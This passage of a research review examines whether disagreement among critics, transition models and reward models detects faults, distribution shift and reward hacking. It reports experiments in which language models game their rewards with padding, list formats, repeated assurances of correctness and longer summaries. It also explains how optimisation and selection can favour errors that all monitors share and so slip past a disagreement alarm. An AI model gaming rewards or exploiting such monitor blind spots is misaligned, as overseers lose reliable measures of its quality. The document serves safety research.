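An ensemble may also flag a new setting without flagging the estimates that are wrong. *BCPPO* (2026) directly tests this with cost critics, which predict future safety costs instead of rewards. It compares the critics' disagreement at each step with the error in their predicted cost. The results were mixed, and the paper concludes that they rule out the claim that disagreement tracks true error or risk. The test covered only states that the trained agents visited, with small changes to their actions, so it provides little evidence about states far from the training data, where there is the most to detect.

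### Familiar states under changed physics

Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, distinguish unfamiliar states from unfamiliar dynamics. Suppose a motor command that used to move a warehouse robot one metre now moves it two. Both positions are familiar from training, so the robot's critics agree about the value of each. Only the transition between them is new, and a critic that scores one state at a time doesn't receive the transition as input.

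The experiments used four simulated tasks with 2,000 episodes each. Half the episodes were normal, a quarter had changed physics, such as different gravity or weaker motors, and a quarter had random changes to the agent's actions. The test for unfamiliar states used states that the agent rarely reached in normal runs, such as those with very high speeds. Dropout in a single critic provided the measure of value uncertainty. The table compares this measure with a prediction check, which compares predicted next states with the actual next state.

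| Task | Value uncertainty, rare states | Value uncertainty, changed physics | Prediction check, changed physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 0.850 | 0.583 | 0.632 |
| Ant (four-legged robot) | 0.877 | 0.376 | 0.853 |
| Pendulum | 0.823 | 0.614 | 0.700 |
| CartPole | 0.755 | 0.669 | 0.647 |

Value uncertainty detected rare states well on all four tasks but was weak at detecting changed physics. On Ant, its AUROC for changed physics was well below chance, so the critic was usually more certain when the motors were faulty than when they worked normally. An ensemble might have scored higher, since dropout did badly in the earlier comparisons, but dropout's general weakness does not explain why the same critic detected rare states so well.

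Unlike a check on single transitions, critics can carry uncertainty about a later state back to earlier ones, because each critic's estimate for a state depends on its estimates for the states that follow. Prashant and colleagues use this to explain cases in which the current transition is normal but its value is uncertain. In such cases, critics could warn of trouble before the agent reaches it.

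### Many value estimates from one critic and one model

*Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Filos, Vértes et al., 2022) gets several value estimates from one critic and one transition model that also predicts rewards, instead of using an ensemble of critic networks. One estimate is the critic's score for the current state. Another is the model's predicted reward for the next step plus the critic's score for the predicted next state. Predicting further ahead gives more estimates of the same value. The paper calls this set of estimates an implicit value ensemble.

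If the model predicts rewards $\hat r_1,\hat r_2,\dots$ and reaches state $\hat s_k$ after $k$ steps, the estimate from looking $k$ steps ahead is

$$\hat v^{k}(s)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma^{i-1}\hat r_i+\gamma^{k}\,\hat v(\hat s_k),$$

where $\hat v$ is the critic and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. With $k=0$, the formula is just the critic's own score. When the outcome of a step is partly random, the program averages over possible futures. The uncertainty signal is the standard deviation of the estimates for different values of $k$.

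Here is an invented example with $\gamma=0.9$. In both states, the critic's own score is 50.

| Steps ahead | Familiar state | Unfamiliar state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 5 + 0.9 × 50 = 50 | 5 + 0.9 × 20 = 23 |
| 2 | 5 + 0.9 × 5 + 0.81 × 50 = 50 | 5 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 80 = 69.8 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 19.2 |

With a perfect critic and a perfect model, every row would contain the same value estimate, because a state's true value equals the expected next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. If the estimates differ by more than sampling noise, the critic or the model is wrong, but the spread does not show which one.

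Agreement between value estimates proves much less than disagreement does. In the wet aisle, suppose the critic values the robot's position at 90, and the model, which learned from the same dry floors, predicts that each step will bring a reward of 9 and lead to another position worth 90. The one-step estimate is then 9 + 0.9 × 90 = 90, and estimates that look further ahead are also 90. The spread is zero, though the robot will collect only 15. Any model, however wrong, has a set of values that fits it perfectly, and if the critic has learned those values, the estimates will always agree.

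Some training methods encourage this. Dreamer, one of the agents Filos and colleagues used, trains its critic only on futures its model predicts, so the critic can pick up the model's mistakes. Filos and colleagues note that directly forcing a model and a critic to agree can produce solutions that are consistent but useless, and argue that training on real data avoids this. But real data can correct the model and critic only in situations the data cover, and the robot has no data from wet aisles.

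One test of distribution shift used a grid of 5 by 5 squares. The experimenters removed every move into or out of the top-left square from the training data, and the spread of the value estimates was higher there than in the visited squares. A simulated wind replaced 10 per cent of the agent's moves with random ones, later raised to 50 per cent. In the stronger wind, an agent that always chose the action with the smallest spread was still less likely to enter the top-left square than one that moved at random. This shows that the spread can help an agent avoid unfamiliar places in stronger wind, but not that it detects the wind. The agent calculates the spread entirely from its learned critic and model, so the change in wind does not affect the spread for any square.

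Filos and colleagues also trained an agent on a limited number of levels in five video games. The spread of its value estimates was higher on unseen levels than on training levels, and the gap narrowed with more training levels. An ordinary ensemble of five critic heads behaved similarly in a single run. Filos and colleagues had added fixed random networks to encourage diverse predictions, as in the work on prior functions, so a standard agent might have shown less spread. They reported average spreads but not detection rates, so the result is hard to compare with fault-detection benchmarks.

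### Nine faults on a lunar lander

*OOD-RL-Bench*, by Mittag and colleagues, measures detection more directly. They fitted eight detectors to 30 normal runs of an agent that lands reliably in LunarLander, then tested each detector on nine faults, with 20 runs of up to 500 steps per fault. Every fault began at step 166, leaving up to 334 steps to detect it. The disagreement detector used an ensemble of transition models, not critics. Each member predicted the next state from the current readings and the agent's commanded action.

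The table gives each detector's average over the nine faults.

| Detector | What raises its score | AUROC | False-positive rate at 95% detection | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction check | The next state differs from the predictions | 0.874 | 0.378 | 271.9 |
| Time-series features | Recent readings follow an unusual pattern | 0.839 | 0.384 | 49.2 |
| Density estimate | Few normal readings lie nearby | 0.730 | 0.609 | 163.1 |
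| Ensemble disagreement | The members' predictions differ | 0.720 | 0.642 | 131.6 |
| Autoencoder | A network fails to reconstruct the readings | 0.705 | 0.668 | 130.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | The readings are far from the normal average | 0.649 | 0.743 | 108.9 |
| Lyapunov divergence | Similar runs separate quickly | 0.539 | 0.742 | 261.6 |
| Cumulative sum | Small deviations build up over time | 0.495 | 0.806 | 145.5 |

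Disagreement came fourth and was not the best detector of any single fault. To catch 95 per cent of faulty steps, it would have to flag almost two in three normal ones, compared with about 95 per cent for a detector no better than chance. That false-positive rate is an average across faults, and it ranged from 0.062 on the best fault to 0.944, practically chance, on the worst. Disagreement did better on average in the later six-environment study, which used only four kinds of fault.

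Mittag and colleagues corrected the benchmark's AUROC figures for the upward drift in fault-free scores described earlier, which can arise because a craft behaves differently near the ground than high above it. They compared each faulty flight, step by step, with a fault-free flight from the same random seed. This correction lowered the AUROC of Lyapunov divergence from 0.901 to 0.539 and that of the prediction check from 0.935 to 0.874.

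This matched-time control does not isolate the fault itself. If a jammed engine pushes the craft sideways while its fault-free twin lands, a detector that reacts only to the unusual position still counts as detecting the fault. A deployed system has no such twin, so its operator would need another way to handle the drift, such as a separate threshold for each stage of the flight.

The delay column shows why a detector that ranks faulty steps well can still raise the alarm too late. Suppose a detector's score is usually about 2 on normal data but once reached 10, so the builder sets the alarm threshold at 10. If a fault raises the usual score to 4, the AUROC is close to 1 because almost every faulty score is higher than almost every normal score, but the detector raises no alarm because no faulty score crosses the threshold.

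When the simulator magnified all the craft's movements, the prediction check had an AUROC of 0.927, but its alarm took 297.3 steps on average. The time-series detector had an AUROC of 0.899 and took 26.9 steps. The differences in delay partly reflect the threshold rules, because the prediction check used the maximum normal score as its threshold and most of the other detectors used a high percentile. A lower threshold would make the prediction check faster but increase its false alarms. Disagreement was about twice as fast as the prediction check on average, but it took 293.5 of the 334 steps on the fault it was slowest to detect.

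Detection also depends on the strength of the fault. The prediction check's AUROC on magnified movements was 0.608 when the simulator enlarged each movement by 15 per cent and 0.927 when it enlarged each to 2.2 times its normal size. An average over nine faults therefore depends on how severe the experimenters made each one.

### What each fault does to the readings

A fault that leaves the current readings and command looking normal should not make the transition models disagree. The table shows how each of the nine faults changes the readings and how well the best of the eight detectors did.

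| Fault | Effect | Best detector | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Adds a random error to every reading | Time-series features | 0.999 |
| Sensor dropout | Sets readings to zero at random | Time-series features | 0.998 |
| Correlation break | Shuffles some readings in time | Time-series features | 0.999 |
| Regime switch | Shifts all readings and makes them more variable | Density estimate | 0.997 |
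| Delay | Replaces readings with earlier ones | Prediction check | 0.697 |
| Stuck actuator | Makes an engine command repeat | Density estimate | 0.919 |
| Scaled dynamics | Magnifies every movement | Prediction check | 0.927 |
| Gradual drift | Magnifies movements more and more over 200 steps | Prediction check | 0.869 |
| Action-dependent dynamics | Magnifies movements only when the agent commands the main engine | Prediction check | 0.636 |

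Sensor noise usually moves the readings away from the training data. The lander's two leg sensors, for example, normally read exactly 0 or 1, so no member has trained on a reading of 0.3. Noise in the other readings can produce combinations that no real flight contains, such as a steep tilt during an otherwise perfect descent. The members then have to extrapolate, so their predictions are likely to differ.

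Sensor dropout has a similar effect in the benchmark because it sets each reading to zero independently at every step, with a probability of up to 80 per cent, so the readings flicker between real values and zero. A sensor that failed and stayed at zero could be much harder to notice, because zero is often an ordinary value. For example, a tilt reading of zero means the craft is upright, so if the tilt sensor failed during a nearly level descent, all the ensemble members could agree on a normal prediction while the craft slowly tipped over.

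A correlation break leaves each reading plausible but mixes values from different moments, so the craft might appear to be high in the air with a leg touching the ground. The transition models receive all eight readings together, so they can react to the impossible combination, but they might miss it if they have learned to ignore one of the readings. A regime switch is more obvious because it moves the readings as a group outside their normal range.

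A detector that sees one state at a time cannot recognise delayed readings, because each reading was correct a moment earlier. Suppose the craft is at 20 metres but its instruments still show the complete state it had at 30 metres. That state is internally consistent and common in training, so the critics' value estimates would agree closely, even though they apply to a position the craft has already left.

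The transition models also receive the current command, but this often fails to expose the delay. An old state and a current command can make an ordinary pair, and then the members agree about what should come next. Comparing their prediction with the next reading helps only a little, because that reading is delayed by the same amount and shows the result of an earlier command. If the agent gave the same command then as now, the prediction will match. This probably explains why even the prediction check had an AUROC of only 0.697, with a false-positive rate of 0.846 at 95 per cent detection.

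The benchmark makes delays harder to detect in one way than they might be in a real craft. Mittag and colleagues added the delay to recordings of completed flights, so the agent never acted on the old readings. An agent that acted on them would correct its course too late and might swing from side to side, which could lead it into unfamiliar states. If each reading had a reliable timestamp, comparing it with a clock would reveal the delay without a learned model. Duplicate sensors would not help if all of them were late, much as the aircraft sensors discussed later agreed on a wrong reading.

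The experimenters ran the stuck-actuator fault live, so the craft responded to it. As with the jammed motor described earlier, disagreement can rise only once the craft reaches an unusual state. The density estimate was the best detector here for the same reason. It detected the unusual states that the fault led to and had no information about the engine.

Scaled dynamics and gradual drift also start with ordinary readings, and gradual drift takes longer to produce clearly abnormal movements. The hardest fault magnified movements only when the agent commanded the main engine. The craft behaved normally the rest of the time, and the prediction check raised no alarm in any of the 20 runs.

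Mittag and colleagues report only the range of results for disagreement across the faults, so this explanation of why it misses some of them is based mainly on how the detector works. The range fits the explanation, since disagreement came close to perfect separation on at least one fault and did no better than chance on at least one other.

### Checking predictions against what happens next

The benchmark's prediction check and the disagreement detector both use an ensemble of transition models. In the prediction check, each member produces several possible next states, and the score is the squared distance between the actual next state and the closest prediction. Using the actual next state raised the average AUROC from 0.720 to 0.874 and cut the false-positive rate at 95 per cent detection from 0.642 to 0.378. It also makes it possible to detect an error that all the members share, if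 the error affects the next reading.

A program can calculate disagreement before the agent acts, but it can check a prediction only after the result is known. A robot could therefore reject a move if its models give widely different estimates of the result. For a move that cannot be undone, the earlier warning may matter more than the prediction check's higher AUROC.

Prediction checks can also miss sensor errors that persist over time, like those from a smudge on a camera lens. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) trained agents with random noise in the sensor readings, then made each error depend on earlier ones while keeping the overall strength of the noise the same. The prediction check they tested had an average AUROC of 0.59 across three control tasks. If a position reading is 10 centimetres too high at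 one step and still about 10 centimetres too high at the next, the movement between the two readings looks right, so there is little prediction error to detect.

The experiments did not include a disagreement detector. It would probably struggle too, because each individual reading stays within the range of noise the models were trained on. DEXTER, the detector proposed in the paper, looks for patterns in the last ten readings and did better than the prediction check in 17 of the 18 tests with these sensor errors. Its AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.99.

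The prediction check did much better than DEXTER on severe faults that appeared in a single step. In CartPole, with faults such as a strong unexpected force or wrongly scaled actions, its AUROC was between 0.90 and 1.0, compared with 0.55 to 0.71 for DEXTER. On milder versions of the same faults, its AUROC was usually around 0.6, and DEXTER did better in four of the five cases.

Nasvytis and colleagues also changed the alarm to use a running total of each score minus the normal average, which resets to zero whenever it becomes negative. If normal scores average 1.0 and a fault raises the average to 1.2, no single score stands out, but after 100 steps the total is about 20. They set the threshold so that about 1 per cent of normal episodes would trigger an alarm.

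With this rule, the prediction check detected the severe CartPole faults within three steps on average. On Reacher, a simulated robot arm, the same method had an AUROC of 0.98 for a severe error in the arm's actions, but the alarm took 192 steps to trigger in episodes of about 200 steps.

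## Experiments that optimise against several reward models

The experimenters who injected faults into simulated machines chose the faults without regard to the detectors' weak points. Reward hacking is harder to detect because optimisation favours high-scoring outputs, including those that the reward models overrate. Researchers have also studied disagreement more closely for reward hacking than for any other misbehaviour.

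Most of the experiments optimise a language model's answers in one of two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the model writes $n$ answers to a request and a program returns the one with the highest reward. In reinforcement learning, the program changes the model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. It usually also applies a KL penalty, which grows as the model moves away from the starting model. With either method, the learned reward can keep rising after the true quality of the answers starts to fall, which researchers call overoptimisation.

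### Why a search is a harder test than a random shift

When a program chooses among answers of equal true quality, the answer with the highest average score is the one with the largest average error. In the earlier case of four reward models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average error has a variance of 0.625, of which 0.5 comes from shared error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, shared error makes up, on average, 80 per cent of the overstatement in the winner's score. At a correlation of 0.9, the figure is 97 per cent.

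In this simple model, the spread is independent of the averaged error, so the winning answer has on average the same spread as an answer picked at random. A disagreement alarm therefore has nothing to detect, even though the program has selected a badly overrated answer. A random shift, such as a new camera, does not favour shared errors as this selection does. Unlike the model, real searches often reach unusual answers on which the private errors are larger, which raises the spread and helps the alarm.

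A builder can try to use that rise by subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average score. This invented example subtracts 0.5 times the variance.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Variance | Penalised score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits a flaw in one member | 4, 5, 5, 6, 25 | 9.0 | 64.4 | −23.2 | 4 |
| Good but unusual | 6, 8, 9, 9, 10 | 8.4 | 1.84 | 7.48 | 8 |
| Padded | 7.9, 8, 8, 8, 8.1 | 8.0 | 0.004 | 8.00 | 3 |

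A search for the highest mean score selects the first answer. Adding the penalty for spread rules that answer out, but the search then selects the padded one because all five members overrate it by about the same amount. Using the lowest of the five scores as the reward would also select the padded answer. Searching for high scores with low spread therefore protects against errors that only one member makes, but favours errors that all members share.

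### How far a search can inflate the score

Afrin and Shihab prove a limit on the damage from best-of-$K$ selection. Let $\bar e_k$ be the averaged error on answer $k$ and $v$ its variance, which depends on the number of members and the correlation between their errors. The proof assumes that the tails of the errors are no heavier than a normal distribution's, so that $\mathbb{E}[e^{t\bar e_k}]\le e^{t^2v/2}$ for every $t$. The error on the selected answer cannot exceed the largest error among the $K$ answers. For any positive $t$,

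$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[\max_k \bar e_k]}\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{t\max_k \bar e_k}\bigr]\;\le\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{t\bar e_k}\bigr]\;\le\;K\,e^{t^2v/2}.$$

Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives a limit of $\ln K/t+tv/2$. This is smallest when $t=\sqrt{2\ln K/v}$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{overstatement}]\le\sqrt{2v\ln K},$$

plus any offset that the models give to every answer to the request, which does not affect the choice. The expected loss in true quality, compared with the best of the $K$ answers, is at most twice the square root.

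With 32 answers, $\ln K$ is 3.47. Four members with independent errors have $v=0.25$, so the search term is $\sqrt{2\times0.25\times3.47}=1.32$ standard deviations of one member's error. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, $v$ is 0.925 and the term is 2.53. The error from search can be almost twice as large in the second ensemble, although the variance between its members is only a tenth as large.

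The number of answers matters less than the correlation. Going from 32 answers to 1,024 multiplies both limits by only 1.41, to 1.86 and 3.58. The correlated ensemble's limit with three answers is already above 1.32, the other ensemble's limit with 32.

Afrin and Shihab simulated normal errors for 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and number of answers. The largest error among the answers averaged at most 79 per cent of the limit, and the selected answer's overstatement averaged at most 56 per cent of it. The limit also applies when a program uses earlier scores to propose each new answer, but only if the errors on each new answer meet the same condition. Reinforcement learning can break that condition by moving the language model towards answers with larger errors.

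### Disagreement and error on ordinary summaries

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) tested whether disagreement between reward models correlates with their errors before any optimisation against them. They copied one pretrained language model several times, gave each copy a new random final layer, and trained each on a different random half of a set of human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts.

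They first used disagreement to choose training data, as in query by committee. At each step the program drew 16 comparisons at random and requested the human label for the one with the highest variance across members. After 4,096 labels, the reward model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

Either the selection rule or the data could have caused that failure, so they tested the disagreement itself. They trained a reward model on all the human comparisons and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained ensembles on labels drawn from those predictions and measured each ensemble's error. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was about 0.25 with 3 members and at most 0.36 with 42, which accounts for 13 per cent of the variance. If both quantities were normally distributed with that correlation, using disagreement to flag the largest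 tenth of errors would give an AUROC of about 0.7.

The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, so its overall confidence was informative even though its members' disagreement was not. Gleave and Irving suspected that members copied from one pretrained model were too similar, and suggested pretraining several models separately. They also thought that ensembles of thousands of models might be accurate enough, though extra members would not reveal a shared error. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, supports the concern about a common starting point. In its experiments, model size and initialisation affected accuracy and calibration more than any other factor tested.

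### Penalising disagreement during optimisation

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) was the first study to optimise language models against reward-model ensembles, and its results were encouraging. The study used a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters, in place of human judges, to label pairs of answers. It then trained five much smaller reward models on those labels, using the same data for each and varying only the random seed. In some experiments, 25 per cent of the labels were wrong, about the rate at which human raters disagree.

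Coste and colleagues compared three rewards: the mean of the five scores, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. In best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 12,500 answers per request, the lowest score and the variance penalty prevented overoptimisation, while the mean prevented it only when the labels were clean. All three rewards did better than a single reward model on the gold model's scores, by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones.

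In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rewards reduced overoptimisation on their own but stopped it only with a small KL penalty, weighted at 0.01. With a single reward model, stopping it required a weight of 0.2, which limited how much the answers improved.

Coste and colleagues also tracked the variance among the five members during reinforcement learning with noisy labels. It rose to about 2.5 times its starting value when the reward was the mean, but by only about 20 per cent when the reward included the variance penalty. The variance would have given a clear warning in the first run, at least on average, while the second run would have looked almost normal. The second run's answers were better, as measured by the gold model, but the variance would also have stayed low if the language model had exploited an error that the members shared.

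The design probably understates that danger. The wrong labels were noise, so they did not teach the reward models a shared bias the way human raters' preference for long answers can.

Later results for the penalty are mixed. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) used it as a baseline for their method in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The table gives the percentage of answers that a stronger judge preferred to a human-written reference.

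| Task and language model | Before training | One reward model, no penalty | Three reward models, variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 |

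On summaries, the penalised ensemble did worse than the single model every time, and in one case the answers ended up worse than before training. On instructions it did better, but only because ordinary training made the answers worse, while the penalised models finished about where they had started. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because each of the three reward models was smaller than the single one, to keep the total size similar. Several of the penalised results also come from a single training run.

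Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, made the KL penalty larger on answers whose scores varied widely between reward models, so that the language model stayed close to its starting behaviour there. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, 80 times with this method and 80 times without it, using ten reward models that differed only because of randomness in training. With the method, final quality varied less from run to run. They also proved that the method lowers the risk of ending up with a model worse than the starting one. The proof assumes that the error on each answer is independent of the others and averages zero, which rules out a bias shared by all the reward models.

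### Members with different pretraining

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested the suggestion that ensemble members need separate pretraining. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each into a reward model five times with different seeds. This gave 25 reward models of each size for each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, answering requests helpfully, and summarising news articles faithfully. They could then compare "pretrain" ensembles, whose members came from five different pretraining runs, with "finetune" ensembles, whose members all came from one.

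The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary validation data, but their scores diverged under best-of-$n$ selection. When one of the largest models picked the best of 64 Reddit summaries, it gave its choices an average score of 2.88. Models from the same pretraining run gave the same summaries 2.63, and models from other runs gave them 2.35. Comparing scores only within the same pretraining run therefore missed about half of the overstatement that models from other runs revealed.

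The differences also affected the quality of the chosen summaries, but the gains were modest. According to a larger reward model, the pretrain ensemble's choices beat the starting model's summaries 90.0 per cent of the time, compared with 87.3 per cent for the finetune ensemble and 85.3 per cent for a single reward model. Both ensembles used the plain average of their members' scores. Subtracting the standard deviation from that average lowered the pretrain ensemble's rate to 89.5 per cent, though it helped a little with the smallest reward models.

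Neither kind of ensemble eliminated reward hacking. In one example, the language model gave a long reply that did not answer the request. Every member of the ensemble rated it above average, but a stronger evaluator gave it a low score.

Eisenstein and colleagues found the same problem in the style of the answers. About 8 per cent of the helpful-assistant training answers were lists, and lists were no more common among the preferred answers than among the rejected ones. After reinforcement learning against a pretrain ensemble, about half of the answers were lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length. News summaries trained for accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid mistakes.

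They conclude that all the members shared these preferences, because training against individual members produced similar habits, although the share of lists rose to about half with only three of the five. They suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from that boundary, where every member may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

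Their measurements also show why a rise in average disagreement can be misleading. During reinforcement learning on Reddit summaries, the members' rankings of new summaries became less alike, especially for members with different pretraining. An alarm based on average disagreement could have detected that change. But the same kind of training also made the summaries longer, which the members rewarded. The alarm might therefore have correctly flagged a failing run and still given low disagreement scores to the summaries that exploited the members' shared preference for length.

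### Four evaluators that failed together

A more recent experiment used evaluators from different developers. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a language model on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, without using the correct answers. After each solution, they asked an evaluator model "Is the answer correct?" and used the logarithm of the probability it assigned to "Yes" as the reward.

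When the model acted as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30 per cent to over 90 per cent. As training continued, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The solutions became full of empty assurances that the answer must be correct, or repeated the final answer many times.

Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the model being trained, Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo. This smoothed the reward curve but didn't prevent the late collapse, in which the ensemble's reward rose while true accuracy fell. The language model had again learned patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators scored highly.

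Averaging logarithms already lowers the reward sharply when one evaluator strongly disagrees with a "Yes". If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the reward is the same as if all four had given it 0.31. The reward kept rising, so it is unlikely that one evaluator was giving the bad solutions a very low probability of "Yes". Milder disagreement was still possible, since "most" evaluators does not mean all of them. The experiment tested averaging and did not monitor the spread, which might have given some warning.

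Giving the evaluator the correct answers to a small share of the problems worked much better than adding more evaluators. Accuracy stayed stable through the extended training when the evaluator's instructions included answers to 10 per cent of the problems, and fell only slightly when they included answers to 1 per cent.

### A proof that ensembles work, and its main assumption

In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove that averaging reward models eliminates reward hacking under certain conditions. As the number of models $n$ grows, the true quality achieved by optimising their average approaches that achieved by optimising the true reward. The gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so halving it takes four times as many models.

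The theorem assumes that the builder draws the ensemble's members independently from a population of possible reward models, and that the population's average score is exactly right for every answer. Training runs with different seeds can satisfy the first assumption. The second rules out shared error. If the population overrates padded answers by 2 points on average, then as members are added, the ensemble's average, which is the language model's target, converges to a score that is 2 points too high for those answers.

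Another result in the paper shows how much an error shared by every member would distort the policy. When the KL penalty has weight $\beta$, the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{\text{reward}/\beta}$ and then rescales. If every member overrates an answer by 2 points, its odds against a correctly scored answer therefore grow by an extra factor of $e^{2/\beta}$, which is about 7 when $\beta$ is 1 and about 55 when $\beta$ is 0.5. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and leave systematic bias to future work.

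The theorem is therefore compatible with the experiment with four evaluators, because the theorem applies when averaging removes all the error, and in the experiment most of the evaluators shared a large part of the error.

### An audit with checkable answers

The maths problems in GSM8K have definite answers, so an experimenter can count, without relying on another reward model, how often a selection rule picks a correct solution. Afrin and Shihab used them to audit five reward models and every subset of the five. For each problem, a small language model wrote 32 solutions, of which about 3 per cent were correct. They tuned the selection rules on one set of problems and tested them on 120 others.

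About 44 of the 120 test problems had at least one correct solution among the 32. The plain average of the five scores picked a correct solution for 12 problems. The variance penalty and the lowest-score rule each picked one for 13, and the best single model picked one for 9. With so few successes, the difference between the penalty and the plain average could easily be due to chance. The 95 per cent interval put the penalty between 1.7 percentage points worse and 4.2 points better than the plain average.

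Averaged over all the subsets, the full ensemble of five picked a correct solution 2.8 percentage points more often than a single member, and it overestimated the quality of its choices less. But even the best rules failed to pick a correct solution on more than two thirds of the problems that had one. The result comes from one task and one weak language model, so it does not show that penalties are useless elsewhere.

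An earlier audit by the same researchers compared one reward model with a set of four from three families, measuring error against a separate reward model. With 32 answers to choose from, the set reduced the overstatement from 1.19 to 0.80 for one language model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for another. The loss in quality relative to the best available answer fell by only 10 to 16 per cent. The four members were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

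### Using disagreement as a penalty or as an alarm

These experiments mostly test whether changing the reward improves the answers. Coste, Ono, Banerjee, Eisenstein, Afrin and their colleagues all tested penalties for disagreement. Rentschler and Roberts tested a plain average, and the theorem by Monteiro Paes and colleagues also concerns averages. Gleave and Irving came closest to testing disagreement as an anomaly detector, because they compared it with error on individual inputs, but those inputs were summaries that no one had optimised.

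Disagreement between reward models can work as a penalty in cases where it would fail as an alarm, and the reverse is also possible. A penalty can improve the average result by steering the language model away from strange answers, even if disagreement is only loosely related to error, whereas an alarm has to separate particular bad answers from good ones. However, a penalty also directly pushes the optimisation towards answers with low disagreement, which an alarm kept outside the reward does not do.

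Once the reward includes the spread between the reward models' scores, a low spread is much weaker evidence that the answers are good. A builder who wants to use the spread in training and also monitor it could put some reward models in the reward and keep others only for monitoring. The results from Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the monitoring models should at least come from different pretraining runs, since models from the same pretraining run as the one that chose the summaries missed much of the overstatement in its scores.

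Selection can weaken the alarm even when it is kept out of the reward. If a developer trains ten language models and releases the one that set off the fewest alarms, that choice is a best-of-ten search for low disagreement. Restarting training with new settings after each alarm has a similar effect. This pressure is much weaker than in reinforcement learning, but like reinforcement learning it favours misbehaviour that the ensemble members don't disagree about.

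### Bad answers that the members learned to like

A language model can hack its reward without producing unfamiliar kinds of text. Gleave and Irving describe an earlier project that collected 60,000 human comparisons between summaries and produced a model that copied the opening sentences of each article. The project's researchers suspected that the labellers, who were short of time, had preferred copied sentences because their accuracy was easy to see.

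Every reward model trained on those comparisons would probably learn the same preference, as with raters who favour long answers, so the models would rarely disagree. More comparisons from the same labellers would make the models agree even more closely, and pretraining them separately would not change the labels. A model trained on the judgments of people with more time might disagree with the rest, but only if those people noticed the problem.

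The list-format answers are a less obvious case. About one in twelve training answers was a list, so a detector would not flag any single list as unusual. The anomaly was that half of all answers had become lists. Counting the lists would have revealed this immediately without any reward models, but only if someone had thought to count them.

No one appears to have published a direct test of whether disagreement between reward models can detect this kind of misbehaviour, or reward hacking more generally. In optimisation experiments, the average spread can rise during a bad run, but some bad answers produce little spread. These experiments do not give a detection rate.

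Recent work on detecting reward hacking uses signals other than disagreement. *RH-Detect* (2026) combines examples from eleven public datasets and tests how well six language models recognise hacking from a record of the behaviour. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to find the training step at which hacking begins, using the model's outputs, the grading criteria and the visible scores. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains a detector on the internal activations of a single reward model, because good answers and exploits can both receive high rewards.

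An experimenter could also test disagreement on the labelled examples in *RH-Detect* by scoring each one with an ensemble and calculating the AUROC and the false-positive rate at 95% detection. The experimenter would need to report results separately for hacks that resemble the reward models' training data and hacks that do not, because a high average could come entirely from the unfamiliar ones. The report should also count the hacks that every member scored above the typical honest answer.

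## Audits of panels of language models

Tests of language models contain thousands of items with known answers, so researchers can give the same items to models from several developers and count how often the models fail together. In some audits the models answer questions, and in others they judge, either by labeling items or by picking the better of two answers. Judging is closer to what a reward model does, but audits of answers matter too, because a model that makes a mistake will often accept the same mistake from another model.

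### One model's surprise at another's answer

The most favourable evidence concerns answers. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested whether a second model can expose mistakes that the first model makes with confidence. The first model, the generator, writes an answer. The second, the verifier, writes nothing. It processes the question and the answer once, and the program records the probability $p_v$ that it gave to each token of the answer. For an answer $\hat y$ of $T$ tokens to a question $x$, the cross-model perplexity is

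$$\mathrm{CMP}(x,\hat y)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_v\bigl(\hat y_t\mid x,\hat y_{<t}\bigr)\right).$$

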